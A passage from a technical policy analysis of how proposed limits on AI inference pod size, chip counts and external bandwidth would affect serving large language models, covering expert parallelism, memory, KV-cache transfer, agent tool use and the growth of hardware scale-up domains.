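4. They return their results to the first GPU, which combines them and starts the next layer.

Each token therefore takes 116 exchanges between GPUs, two in each of 58 layers. For each user to receive 20 tokens a second, each layer has to finish in under a millisecond.

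Linking many GPUs helps because they can share one copy of the weights. If 72 B200-class GPUs share a copy, each reads about 9 GB per pass, which takes 1.2 milliseconds. If the same GPUs work as nine separate groups of eight, each group needs its own copy and each GPU has to read 84 GB, which takes over 10 milliseconds. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives this as the main reason wider expert parallelism gets more output from each GPU. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also predicts that each server's output rises as more servers share the experts.

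### The memory floor

The weights must first fit in the pod's memory, with room left for KV caches. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with a frontier model of 6 trillion parameters, the size Lucid Computing estimates for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Both use one byte per parameter.

| | Limit A (as a hard cap) | Limit B | Limit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the pod | 16 H100s | 128 H100s | 72 GB200 GPUs |
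| Memory | 1.3 TB | 10.2 TB | 13.5 TB |
| Left after loading 671 billion parameters | 0.6 TB | 9.6 TB | 12.8 TB |
| Left after loading 6 trillion parameters | 4.7 TB too little | 4.2 TB | 7.5 TB |

DeepSeek-V3 fits in all three pods, though tightly under limit A. The 0.6 TB left there would hold the caches for about 1,000 conversations of 8,000 tokens, but only about 60 of 140,000 tokens, the median prompt length in a test that SemiAnalysis built from real coding-agent sessions.

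The 6-trillion-parameter model would need almost five times the memory that limit A allows. Newer chips would not help, because six or seven GB200-generation GPUs already reach limit A's ceilings on memory and computing capacity.

An operator could keep the rest of the weights in the servers' ordinary memory, which the draft does not count, and load them onto the chips for each pass. Sixteen H100s can load about 1 TB a second this way, so a pass for a large batch would take nearly five seconds, and a 500-token answer about 40 minutes. A single user would get faster output, about three tokens a second, because Lucid Computing's assumed model uses only 400 billion parameters per token.

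The same trick works well for one person using a smaller MoE model. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer GPU, can run the full DeepSeek-V3 model at almost 20 tokens a second. The memory floor therefore limits how cheaply an operator can serve many people. A determined operator could still run a very large model slowly for a few people, but limit A would in effect ban the largest models from commercial services.

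### How much data the experts exchange

DeepSeek sends each of the 7,168 numbers to the experts as one byte and gets two bytes back. With eight experts and 58 layers, the traffic for one token is:

7,168 × 8 × (1 + 2) × 58 ≈ 10 MB

This is an upper bound, because a token sometimes goes to an expert on the same GPU. The shared expert adds nothing to the total in DeepSeek's system because every GPU has a copy of it.

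DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports that each of its eight-GPU H800 servers generates an average of 14,800 tokens a second. That is 1,850 tokens a second per GPU, so each GPU has to send and receive up to 18.5 GB/s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links inside the server.

A 400 Gbit/s link between servers carries about 40 GB/s in practice, according to Zhao and colleagues. Expert traffic would use almost half of that, compared with 12% of the 160 GB/s that the H800's links achieve inside a server and 2% of the 900 GB/s available to each GPU in a GB200 rack.

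Even when a layer's exchanges use only half of a link's capacity, they normally can't run at the same time as its computation. DeepSeek therefore divides each batch in two and sends the data for one half while it computes the other.

Link speed also limits how fast a user can receive an answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate this limit for a system where each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. With 400 Gbit/s links, communication alone takes 14.8 milliseconds per token, which allows at most 67 tokens a second. At the GB200 rack's link speed, the theoretical maximum is about 1,200. Real systems are well below that maximum, and smaller batches can exceed 67 tokens a second on the slower links because they send less data.

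Limit A's 25 Gbit/s would be far too slow for expert parallelism if it also applied to the link between the two servers in a group of 16 chips. About half the traffic would cross that link, so at DeepSeek's output rate each server would have to send 74 GB/s over a link that carries 3 GB/s. Each server would therefore have to work on its own, and one with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, slightly too little for DeepSeek-V3's weights. An operator could instead use eight H200s, which have the same computing speed and 1.1 TB of memory in total.

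### Published systems with 96 to 160 accelerators

DeepSeek uses separate groups of GPUs for the two phases of a request. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of 32 H800s for prefill and 144 for decode. The decode group alone slightly exceeds limit B.

Shrinking the pod to 128 GPUs would probably cost little. It could use 96 GPUs for decode and 32 for prefill, and each decode GPU would read roughly 7 GB of weights per pass instead of 4.7 GB. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports an open-source system that handles both phases on 96 H100s. The system generated 22,300 tokens a second per server from 2,000-token prompts, at $0.20 per million tokens generated. DeepSeek's own servers generated two-thirds as many tokens a second, but that figure is an average over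 real traffic on chips with slower links.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 of its Ascend 910 chips in a single scale-up domain. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, ran DeepSeek-R1 on it with 160 chips for decode. Each chip consists of two dies, and each die held one expert per layer. The team measured 1,943 tokens a second per chip when each user received at least 20 tokens a second, and 538 when each user received at least 67. Their efficiency figures imply that 160 of these chips have about as much 8-bit computing capacity as 122 H100s. The decode group would fit under limit B if the limit were set in H100-equivalents, but not if it were set in chips.

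None of these systems ran the same model on the same chips in groups of different sizes, so they show which sizes work well but not how much a smaller group would cost.

### The same chips in groups of eight and 72

The best evidence on group size comes from InferenceX, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis updates continuously. Nvidia sells its B200 and B300 GPUs in eight-GPU servers and very similar chips in 72-GPU racks, called GB200 and GB300 NVL72. A GPU costs about the same per hour in either form. The table gives the cost per million tokens for two DeepSeek models, at July 2026 prices. The R1 test uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The test of V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, replays sessions with coding agents.

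| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Eight-GPU servers | 72-GPU rack | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 76 | $0.198 | $0.090 | 2.2 |
| R1 | 120 | $0.433 | $0.130 | 3.3 |
| R1 | 164 | $0.640 | $0.632 | 1.0 |
| V4 Pro | 90 | $0.029 | $0.007 | 4 |
| V4 Pro | 155 | $0.091 | $0.032 | 2.9 |
| V4 Pro | 220 | $0.166 | $0.112 | 1.5 |

SemiAnalysis reports that when running R1 at 76 tokens a second, each GPU in the rack produced 2.4 times as much as one in an eight-GPU server. With V4 Pro at 90 tokens a second, it produced four times as much. At that speed, the eight-GPU server handled about 30 requests at once and the rack about 515. V4 Pro probably gains more because it is the larger model, so its weights take up more of a small server's memory.

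The ratios are approximate. When a system uses separate GPUs for prefill and decode, SemiAnalysis divides the cost by the number of GPUs in one phase instead of the total, and it warns that this makes some comparisons unfair. The eight-GPU results may also overstate how well isolated servers perform, because some configurations link several servers together. Patel and colleagues found that linked B200 servers, with separate groups for prefill and decode, beat single servers at moderate speeds.

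The results also change as engineers improve the software. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that the GB200 rack had almost no advantage with R1 at 130 tokens a second, but in the later results in the table, it costs a third as much at 120. Two sets of results for V4 Pro on coding sessions differ on which hardware is cheaper at around 150 tokens a second. In one, the rack costs about a third as much as the eight-GPU servers. In the other, SemiAnalysis puts the servers at $0.121 and the rack at $0.179. At 70 to 90 tokens a second, the rack costs about a quarter as much in both.

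### Newer chips and larger groups

Headline comparisons often combine several improvements. Patel and colleagues report that a GB300 rack can produce up to 100 times as much output per GPU as H100 servers, but the rack has newer chips, a larger scale-up domain and weights stored at lower precision, which halves their size. At the same precision, the figure falls to 65.

Comparing three systems on the same R1 test separates the effect of newer chips from the effect of linking more of them. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200* compares two generations of eight-GPU servers, and SemiAnalysis also compares the older H200 servers with the GB200 rack. The B200 figures below are estimates from the nearest published speeds.

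| | 65 tokens per second for each user | 99 tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| H200, eight GPUs (tokens per second per GPU) | 1,065 | 746 |
| B200, eight GPUs | about 3,450 | about 1,350 |
| GB200, 72 GPUs | 6,057 | 4,759 |
| Gain from newer chips | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Gain from the larger group | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |

The rack produces about six times as much output per GPU as the H200 servers at both speeds. Most of the gain comes from the newer chips at 65 tokens a second, and from the larger group of linked chips at 99. A state that kept its servers small could therefore still cut costs by buying newer chips, unless the rule limited computing capacity, as limit A does.

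### How the penalty depends on speed

With R1, the larger group helps most at moderate speeds. If users accept slow answers, even an eight-GPU server can run fairly large batches, so each read of the weights serves many requests. At moderate speeds, each pass must be quick and the batch large, which takes the combined memory bandwidth of many GPUs. If users want very fast answers, batches must be small on any hardware. At 164 tokens a second, the eight-GPU configuration handled about 21 requests at once and the rack about 27.

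With very small batches, latency limits exchanges between chips, so the rack's extra bandwidth hardly helps. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*, when V4 Pro ran on fixed prompts instead of coding sessions, the rack was 3.8 times cheaper than the eight-GPU servers at 71 tokens a second but slightly more expensive at 187. SemiAnalysis also reports that on coding sessions at 159 tokens a second, even eight-GPU servers with the older B200 chips were cheaper than the GB300 rack.

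An eight-GPU server can be faster than a rack for a single user. On such a server, TileRT, a program that keeps each GPU working continuously instead of starting thousands of small tasks, generated 340 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5.1. The best result on a GB300 rack with ordinary software was 181 tokens a second. But the server could handle only one request at a time, and few customers would pay for that.

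Most answers do not need that speed. Patel and colleagues found that a typical commercial provider of R1 delivered about 35 tokens a second to each user. If the pattern in R1's results holds at that speed, small servers might be less than twice as expensive as a rack, though the direct comparisons start at higher speeds. Coding agents and reasoning models generate long chains of text before they finish, so they gain more from the speeds at which the rack has its largest advantage. Some customers will also pay much more for speed. Anthropic's fast mode, launched in early 2026, was about 2.5 times as fast as its normal service and cost 6 to 12 times as much.

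### Ways to manage with fewer linked chips

Lower precision saves both memory and reading time. V4 Pro's weights would not fit under limit A at one byte per parameter, but they would at half a byte, where they take up 0.8 TB. A 6-trillion-parameter model would still need 3 TB at that precision. To fit, it would have to use about 1.7 bits per parameter, which would leave no memory for users' caches.

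The effect of half-byte weights on quality is hard to measure. R1 scored very slightly worse with them than with one-byte weights on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Patel and colleagues caution that the test is too easy to show much and that users may notice a larger difference.

Lower precision can also reduce the traffic between experts. If the experts' results used one byte per number instead of two, total traffic would fall by a third. Zhao and colleagues tried a more accurate 8-bit format for this step, but did not adopt it because converting the numbers could have added 50–100% to the time.

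DeepSeek-V3 can also generate more tokens per pass by predicting the token after next and checking that prediction during the following pass. Zhao and colleagues report that 80–90% of these predictions are right, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. In one configuration, Patel and colleagues found that predicting ahead cut the cost of R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens. The technique works in a pod of any size, so it lowers costs under limit A but doesn't close the gap with larger groups. It helps less with large batches, which leave the GPUs less spare computing capacity.

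Developers could also build smaller models. With a quarter of its memory reserved for caches, a pod under limit A could hold about 1 trillion parameters at one byte each, or 2 trillion at half a byte. That is enough for most open models and for many uses. But developers would have to give up whatever the largest models do better, or get the same ability from fewer parameters. Dense models avoid expert traffic but need much more arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training the dense Llama 3.1 405B takes almost ten times as much computation per token as training DeepSeek-V3.

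Pipelining comes closest to avoiding the memory floor. Each server holds a few consecutive layers and passes the token's state to the next server. With DeepSeek-V3, each handover sends about 14 KB per token, some 700 times less than the traffic between experts. Zuo and colleagues note that ordinary networks between servers handle this traffic well.

A pipeline is slower because its servers work on each token one after another. Adding servers provides more memory but does not reduce the time per token, whereas wide expert parallelism lets all the GPUs read their share of a layer at once. For a large batch on Lucid Computing's 6-trillion-parameter model, groups of 16 H100s in a pipeline would need at least 0.11 seconds per token just to read the weights, so users would get fewer than ten tokens a second, compared with about 90 from a single GB200 rack.

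Some users would accept that, and 25 Gbit/s is more than enough for the handovers. But a hard cap would prohibit this setup because the linked servers would count as one cluster, as would several pods running one climate model.

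## What has to pass between inference pods?

A pod that holds a complete copy of a model needs little from outside except requests. At full load with text traffic, it needs roughly 10 to 50 Mbit/s, which is well within limit C but above limit B. Operators now also move large caches of past conversation between machines, which neither limit would allow at a useful rate.

Traffic between experts stays inside the pod, and each answer depends only on the model's weights and the user's prompt, so only text, images and other results cross the pod's boundary.

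### Two estimates of the traffic

Scher and Thiergart compare training and serving Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100s. They estimate that exchanging gradients during training takes 131 GB/s in each direction.

For serving, they start from the size of a token. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read prompts at about 5,000 tokens a second. Scaled up to 128 GPUs, the incoming traffic is:

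5,000 × (128 / 16) × 17 / 8 ≈ 85,000 bytes per second

This is 85 kB/s, about 1.5 million times less than training needs. Answers need only about 17 kB/s, because the model generates text more slowly than it processes input.

But a cheater could train with much less than 131 GB/s. Scher and Thiergart assume that compression could shrink the gradients 100-fold and that pods could exchange them 100 times less often, which would reduce the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB/s. They set limit B at 125 kB/s (1 Mbit/s) to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower. This limit is only 1.5 times their estimate of the bandwidth needed for serving.

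Faster software has since used up that margin. LMSYS reports processing 52,300 input tokens a second on each eight-GPU H100 server, about 21 times the Llama estimate's speed per GPU. A pod of 128 H100s processing only prompts at this rate would take in 14 Mbit/s. For a more typical mix of input and output, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports up to 11,056 tokens a second per GPU, with prompts eight times as long as the answers. At 17 bits per token, 72 of these GPUs would take in 12 Mbit/s and send out 1.5 Mbit/s.

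Scher and Thiergart think text could be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would bring even 14 Mbit/s within limit B. Without that compression, a pod under limit B could read less than a tenth of the text its chips are able to process.

Lucid Computing makes more cautious assumptions. It estimates that a 72-GPU rack running a 6-trillion-parameter model could read at most 450,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB/s, which Lucid Computing triples to allow for encryption, formatting and retries. Requests full of images could raise the total to 30–60 MB/s, so it chose a cap of 125 MB/s (1 Gbit/s), at least twice its worst case.

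The real margin may be larger, because Lucid Computing treats 360 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second as half of the rack's peak, while SemiAnalysis' specifications list that figure as the full peak for ordinary dense arithmetic. At half of this lower peak, the rack would read only 225,000 tokens a second.

### The MIRI experiment

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements from a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. They used two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. They measured training with two small language models, which had 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters. To measure serving, they generated text with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and images and five-second videos with other models.

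Training produced about 1 GB/s of traffic between the servers, averaged over five minutes, and 2–3 GB/s in later runs. Text generation produced about 10 kB/s. Image generation peaked near 700 kB/s, with one request every two seconds. Video generation produced less traffic because each clip took much longer to compute. DiLoCo, a training method that exchanges data only every 500 steps, cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts of 150–200 MB/s were still easy to detect.

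All the serving tests stayed below the 1 MB/s threshold that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for their setup, except for a brief spike while a model was loading. But limit B is one-eighth of that threshold, and the image peaks would be almost six times limit B.

The hundred-thousandfold gap between training and text generation is weak evidence about a busy commercial pod, because these servers were handling very few requests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for a production system with 72 GPUs, about 140 times the traffic they measured. That exceeds both their test threshold and the 1–10 Mbit/s default they suggest.

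They acknowledge other limitations. Their models fit on one or two GPUs, while production systems often spread a model over dozens. They left out common optimizations such as KV caching. Their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and ran as software on the operator's machines, where the operator could easily falsify its results.

### Images and video

The image test suggests that each picture is about 1.4 MB. If 128 GPUs each produced images as fast as the four in the experiment, they would send out about 180 Mbit/s in total. Limit C would allow this, but limit B would allow less than 1% of it. Better image compression would reduce the shortfall but not eliminate it.

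High-definition video needs about 8 Mbit/s when compressed for ordinary streaming. At that rate, a one-minute clip is 60 MB and would take 8 minutes to leave a pod under limit B and half a second under limit C. A pod could send about 125 such streams in real time under limit C, but not even one under limit B.

Scher and Thiergart list images and video as an unsolved problem for their proposal. They suggest restricting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely.

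### Loading the weights

A pod also needs a copy of the model before it can answer anything. Scher and Thiergart point out that the 810 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to send at 1 Mbit/s. They would take 1.8 hours at 1 Gbit/s and 16 seconds at 400 Gbit/s. A model with 6 trillion one-byte parameters would take 18 months under limit B and 13 hours under limit C.

SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs $2.65 an hour, or about $190 an hour for a rack of 72. Leaving the rack idle while it received 800 GB of weights would cost about $340 under limit C and $340,000 under limit B. These are upper estimates, because a pod with enough spare memory could keep serving its old model during the transfer.

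Scher and Thiergart's solution is to switch the pod to its fast connection occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours, but pods could exchange training updates during these windows. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a server trusted by the inspectors could receive the weights, check them and then send them into the pod. They also note that loading weights, unlike training, moves data in only one direction, so a window could allow only incoming data.

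### Moving a conversation between machines

Operators that use separate machines for prefill (reading prompts) and decode (writing answers) have to send each conversation's KV cache from the first machine to the second.

The cache is far larger than the text it represents. For every token, Llama 3.1 70B stores two sets of numbers (keys and values) in each of 80 layers. Each set has eight groups of 128 numbers, at two bytes each. The cache per token is therefore:

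2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A conversation of 131,072 tokens (usually written 128K), about the length of a long novel, has a 43 GB cache. The table compares this with the smaller caches of three other models. One is an internal trillion-parameter model described in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University. Another is DeepSeek's latest small-cache design, which needs 890 bytes per token according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

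| Data for one 128K-token conversation | Size | 1 Mbit/s (limit B) | 1 Gbit/s (limit C) | 25 Gbit/s (limit A) | 400 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.28 MB | 2 seconds | 2 ms | 0.1 ms | under 0.01 ms |
| Cache, Llama 3.1 70B | 43 GB | 4 days | 6 minutes | 14 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Cache, DeepSeek-V3 | 9.2 GB | 20 hours | 73 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Cache, Moonshot's model | 2.4 GB | 5 hours | 19 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
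| Cache, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.12 GB | 16 minutes | 0.9 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

Under limit C, sending the text and processing it again would often be quicker than sending the cache. Moonshot's model processes a 128K prompt in 7.4 seconds on eight H200 GPUs, less than half the time it would take to send the prompt's cache over the link.

Under limit C, even DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's small caches would overload the link, because the whole pod shares it. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each prompt token, so a GB200 rack at half its 8-bit peak could in principle read more than 80 such prompts a second, if attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) took no extra work. But the link could send only one of their caches a second. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) makes the general point that smaller caches let a system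 handle more requests, so the total traffic doesn't necessarily fall.

Separating the two phases inside a pod avoids this problem. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) found that sending the cache over NVLink took about 1% as long as the computation. Pods under limits B and C are big enough to contain both kinds of machine.

Operators would lose the option of reading prompts in one pod and writing answers in another. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates the benefit of this split, using measured speeds in a mathematical model of the whole system. A system with 32 H200s for long prompts and 64 cheaper H20s for everything else handled 54% more requests than 96 H20s, but only about 15% more for the same money. The connection between the two groups carried 13 Gbit/s on average, which would fit within limit A's bandwidth but not limit C's. Models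 with conventional attention need far more bandwidth; one of them, MiniMax-M2.5, produced cache data at about 60 Gbit/s on eight GPUs.

### Prompt caches for agents

Caches matter most for AI agents, which call the model repeatedly during a task. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 350,000 model calls made by 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median call included 119,000 tokens of earlier context but only 875 new ones, and the model wrote 214 tokens in reply. Caches supplied 95.7% of all input tokens, at about a tenth of the price of fresh input.

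Lucid Computing's random router would make most of these caches useless. Each router serves at least 100 pods, so an agent's next call has at most a 1% chance of reaching the pod that holds its cache. The company's bandwidth estimate includes the repeated text. It accepts that random routing will probably reduce performance, but does not estimate by how much.

Zhu and colleagues' figures suggest that without any caches, the models would have had to process about 23 times as many input tokens. Cached tokens made up 59.5% of the developers' estimated bill, so charging ten times as much for them would make the whole bill about six times as high. Losing the caches would affect chatbot users with short conversations much less.

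Under Limit B there is no random router, so an operator could keep each session in one pod. Some caches would still be missing when needed, because the GPUs run out of memory. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) reports that this happened on 7.6% of turns in a simulation of coding agents. If 7.6% of the cached tokens in Zhu and colleagues' data had to be processed again, the bill would rise by about 40%. Keeping copies of the caches in ordinary memory or on disks inside the pod could prevent much of that increase.

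Keeping the caches on shared storage outside the pod would not work under either limit. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that loading caches from storage already slows agents in data centres where each eight-GPU server has a storage link of up to 400 Gbit/s. Limit C gives a whole rack 1/400 of that.

Storage inside the pod could also help a cheater train a model too large for the pod's memory, so Lucid Computing wants inspectors to limit it. Its reference pod has just 4 TB of fast storage, enough for about 430 of the DeepSeek-V3 conversations in the table.

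### Tools outside the pod

Agents also search the web, run code and open files. Lucid Computing would ban all of this inside the pod. The model would instead write a short, structured request for a tool, and a program outside would run the tool and send the result back as a new prompt.

This would change little for many coding agents, whose tools already run on the developer's own computer. Zhu and colleagues found that an average task involved 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, and took 4.3 minutes. If crossing the boundary added 0.1 seconds to each model call, the task would take about a second longer.

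Rereading the conversation after every tool call would take much longer. With a context of 128K tokens, Moonshot's model would spend about 65 seconds rereading over 8.8 calls if it ran on eight H200s without a cache. The random router causes this delay. Under limit B, a session can stay in one pod, so an agent could use outside tools without the delay. Only the new text would have to cross the boundary, which would take about 15 milliseconds for the median 875 tokens at 17 bits each.

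### Which methods survive

The table assumes that the model fits in one pod and that limit C includes Lucid Computing's random router.

| Serving method | Limit A (as a hard cap) | Limit B | Limit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | At reduced speed, or with strong compression | Yes |
| Images and video | Yes | Very few | Yes |
| Loading a new model | Minutes | Only through fast windows | Hours |
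| Reading and writing on separate machines in one pod | Yes, within a server | Yes | Yes |
| Reading and writing in separate pods | Bandwidth allows it for models with small caches | No | No |
| Prompt caches kept in the pod | Yes | Yes | Rarely usable |
| Agents with outside tools | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with much more rereading |

Limit A allows ample bandwidth for all the traffic that a separate copy of a model needs. But as with linked climate pods, its definition of a cluster would prohibit using one pod to process prompts for another.

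## What happens when fixed caps meet ever larger inference hardware?

The effect of a fixed size cap would soon change as hardware improved. Nvidia's standard rack held 72 GPUs in both 2024 and 2026, but its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose by a factor of about three and a half. A cap of 72 chips would therefore have allowed that much more computing power in 2026. A cap of 128 H100-equivalents would have allowed 50 of the rack's GPUs in 2024 but only 14 in 2026.

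### The growth of scale-up domains

The table lists how many accelerators each maker connects with its fastest links. The H100-equivalents are based on peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, or 16-bit for the TPU v4 and the Atlas 900 A3.

| System | Year | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 pod | 2021 | 4,096 | 1,100 | In use |
| Nvidia H100 server | 2022 | 8 | 8 | Shipped |
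| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 180 | Shipped |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | 180 | Shipped |
| Huawei Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix384) | 2025 | 384 | 300 | Shipped |
| Google Ironwood TPU pod | 2025 | 9,216 | 21,500 | In use |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 640 | Shipped |
| AMD Helios | 2026 | 72 | 710 | Shipped |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 2026 | 1,024 | 520 | In service |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | 2026 | 4,096 | 4,000 | Announced |
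| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 2027 or 2028 | 144 | 1,300–2,500 | Announced |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576 | Uncertain | 576 | 5,000–10,000 | Announced |

The figure of 180 for the GB200 rack comes from its 8-bit peak and is slightly above the 160 that follows from Parshall's estimate for servers. Google's pods are much larger than the others, but each TPU has direct links to only a few neighbours, so a message to a distant chip must pass through other chips. Nvidia and AMD instead use switches to connect every pair of GPUs in a rack.

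In November 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin rack had shipped. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running their first Helios racks. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on its 2025 chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

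Announced system sizes are a poor guide to delivered ones. In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised up to 8,192 chips in the Atlas 950 and 15,488 in the Atlas 960. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026), however, gave the existing maximum as 1,024 chips and the new one as 4,096. Huawei may still build the larger versions.

Nvidia's move to larger groups may also be delayed. It plans to offer its Rubin Ultra GPUs in groups of 72, 144 and 576, and a later generation in groups of 1,152. But SemiAnalysis expects the 144-GPU rack, called Kyber, to slip to 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). If so, Nvidia's largest group in 2027 might still have 72 GPUs. The company replied that its roadmap was intact.

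### What counts as one chip

A modern accelerator is a package that can contain several dies, the separate pieces of silicon that do the computing. Makers do not agree on whether to count packages or dies. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs have two dies each.

In 2025, Nvidia started counting dies in its product names, then went back to counting packages. The name "NVL576" originally meant 144 packages with four dies each, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains. It now means 576 packages in eight racks. An agreement that allowed 576 GPUs without defining "GPU" would have permitted four times as many packages under the second meaning as under the first.

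Whether dies or packages are counted also affects comparisons between countries. Xu claimed that the planned Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's rival system. That figure counts the 144 dies in the Nvidia rack; counting its 72 packages instead would raise the ratio to about 114. A cap on the number of chips would therefore need a legal definition of a chip. Counting packages would encourage makers to put more silicon in each one, and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor would count as a single chip.

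### Why makers build larger domains

Larger models need more memory. newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a Huawei press release, presents the Atlas 960E as a machine for models with 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 10 TB. That would leave 3.5 TB for users' conversations on a GB200 rack and 10.7 TB on a Vera Rubin rack, which has 20.7 TB according to Nvidia.

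Long contexts fill that space quickly. If the model's cache were as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, a conversation of one million tokens would take up 70 GB. The GB200 rack could hold about 50 of these conversations and the Vera Rubin rack about 150.

Speed is the other reason. With large batches, a GB200 rack would need at least 17 milliseconds to read the full 10 TB for each token, which limits each user to about 58 tokens a second. Nvidia's specifications imply that a Rubin GPU reads 20 TB a second, so a rack of 72 would need 7 milliseconds. Eight racks sharing one copy would need less than a millisecond, although delays between chips would take up much of the time. The previous comparisons of eight-GPU servers with racks found large savings from wider sharing, but they covered at most 72 GPUs, so they don't measure how much 576 would add.

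### What holds the growth back

Copper cables are cheap and reliable but only work over short distances. Xu says they can connect two cabinets at most. Nvidia fits 5,000 of them into the back of each Vera Rubin rack. For Kyber, it plans to replace the cables with a rigid circuit board, because a cabled version would need more than 20,000. Tom's Hardware reports that the board has 78 layers and that the delay was due to problems in manufacturing it.

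Optical links reach much further but use more power and fail more often. An Atlas 960E would need 48,000 conventional optical modules to connect its 4,096 chips, or nearly 12 per chip. Huawei instead uses 5,500 larger optical units placed close to the chips, which it says saves more than 550 kW. That is almost as much as the 600 kW that Nvidia planned in 2025 for a whole Kyber rack, according to Data Center Dynamics.

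Failures become more frequent as a domain grows. If each accelerator, together with its links, failed once every five years on average, a server of eight would have a failure every seven or eight months, a rack of 72 every 25 days and a pod of 4,096 every 11 hours. The largest pods would be almost useless if each failure stopped the whole group, so makers design them to keep running. Nvidia's new rack can operate while technicians replace a switch, and Huawei claims 99.8% availability for the Atlas 960E, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year.

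Customers may also refuse the added complexity. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia cancelled a pair of linked 72-GPU racks because its largest customers did not want to run two cabinets as one machine.

### How the caps drift

Limit C's GB200 rack, running at half its peak 8-bit speed, would need about nine weeks to reach the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A Vera Rubin rack would need 18 days. To reach 10^27 FLOP, the GB200 rack would need about 180 years and the Vera Rubin rack about 50.

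If 8-bit speed kept growing 3.5-fold every two years, a rack of 72 GPUs would match Parshall's 20,000 H100s in about 2032. A single pod could then complete a frontier-scale run in about two years, regardless of the limit on its external link. But the rack's 16-bit speed grew only about 1.6-fold between 2024 and 2026, and at that rate it would not match the H100s until the mid-2040s. Both growth rates are based on only two hardware generations, which is too few to establish a trend.

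A cap in H100-equivalents fixes the maximum computing capacity of a pod, so a pod can hold fewer chips of each new generation. Limit A allows 16 H100s, six or seven GB200-generation GPUs, or a single Rubin GPU. Nvidia's original four-die design for Rubin Ultra would have been worth about 17.5 H100-equivalents, so a single accelerator would have exceeded the limit. Nvidia has reportedly switched to a two-die version, but a later chip will probably exceed the limit too.

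The conversion also depends on the precision chosen. A Vera Rubin rack equals 640 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and 290 in 16-bit. The H100 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so no direct comparison is possible there. A rule would have to specify a precision, and manufacturers could then design chips that are slow at that precision and fast at another.

### Who gains from each unit

A pod of 128 H100s, as in limit B, has 128 chips, 128 H100-equivalents and 10.2 TB of memory. A rule could cap a pod at any one of these numbers. The table shows what each cap would allow with the newest chips from three makers.

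| Cap | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 chips | 1,130 H100-equivalents, 37 TB | 1,260 H100-equivalents, 55 TB | 65 H100-equivalents, 18 TB |
| 128 H100-equivalents | 14 chips, 4 TB | 13 chips, 5.6 TB | 253 chips, 36 TB |
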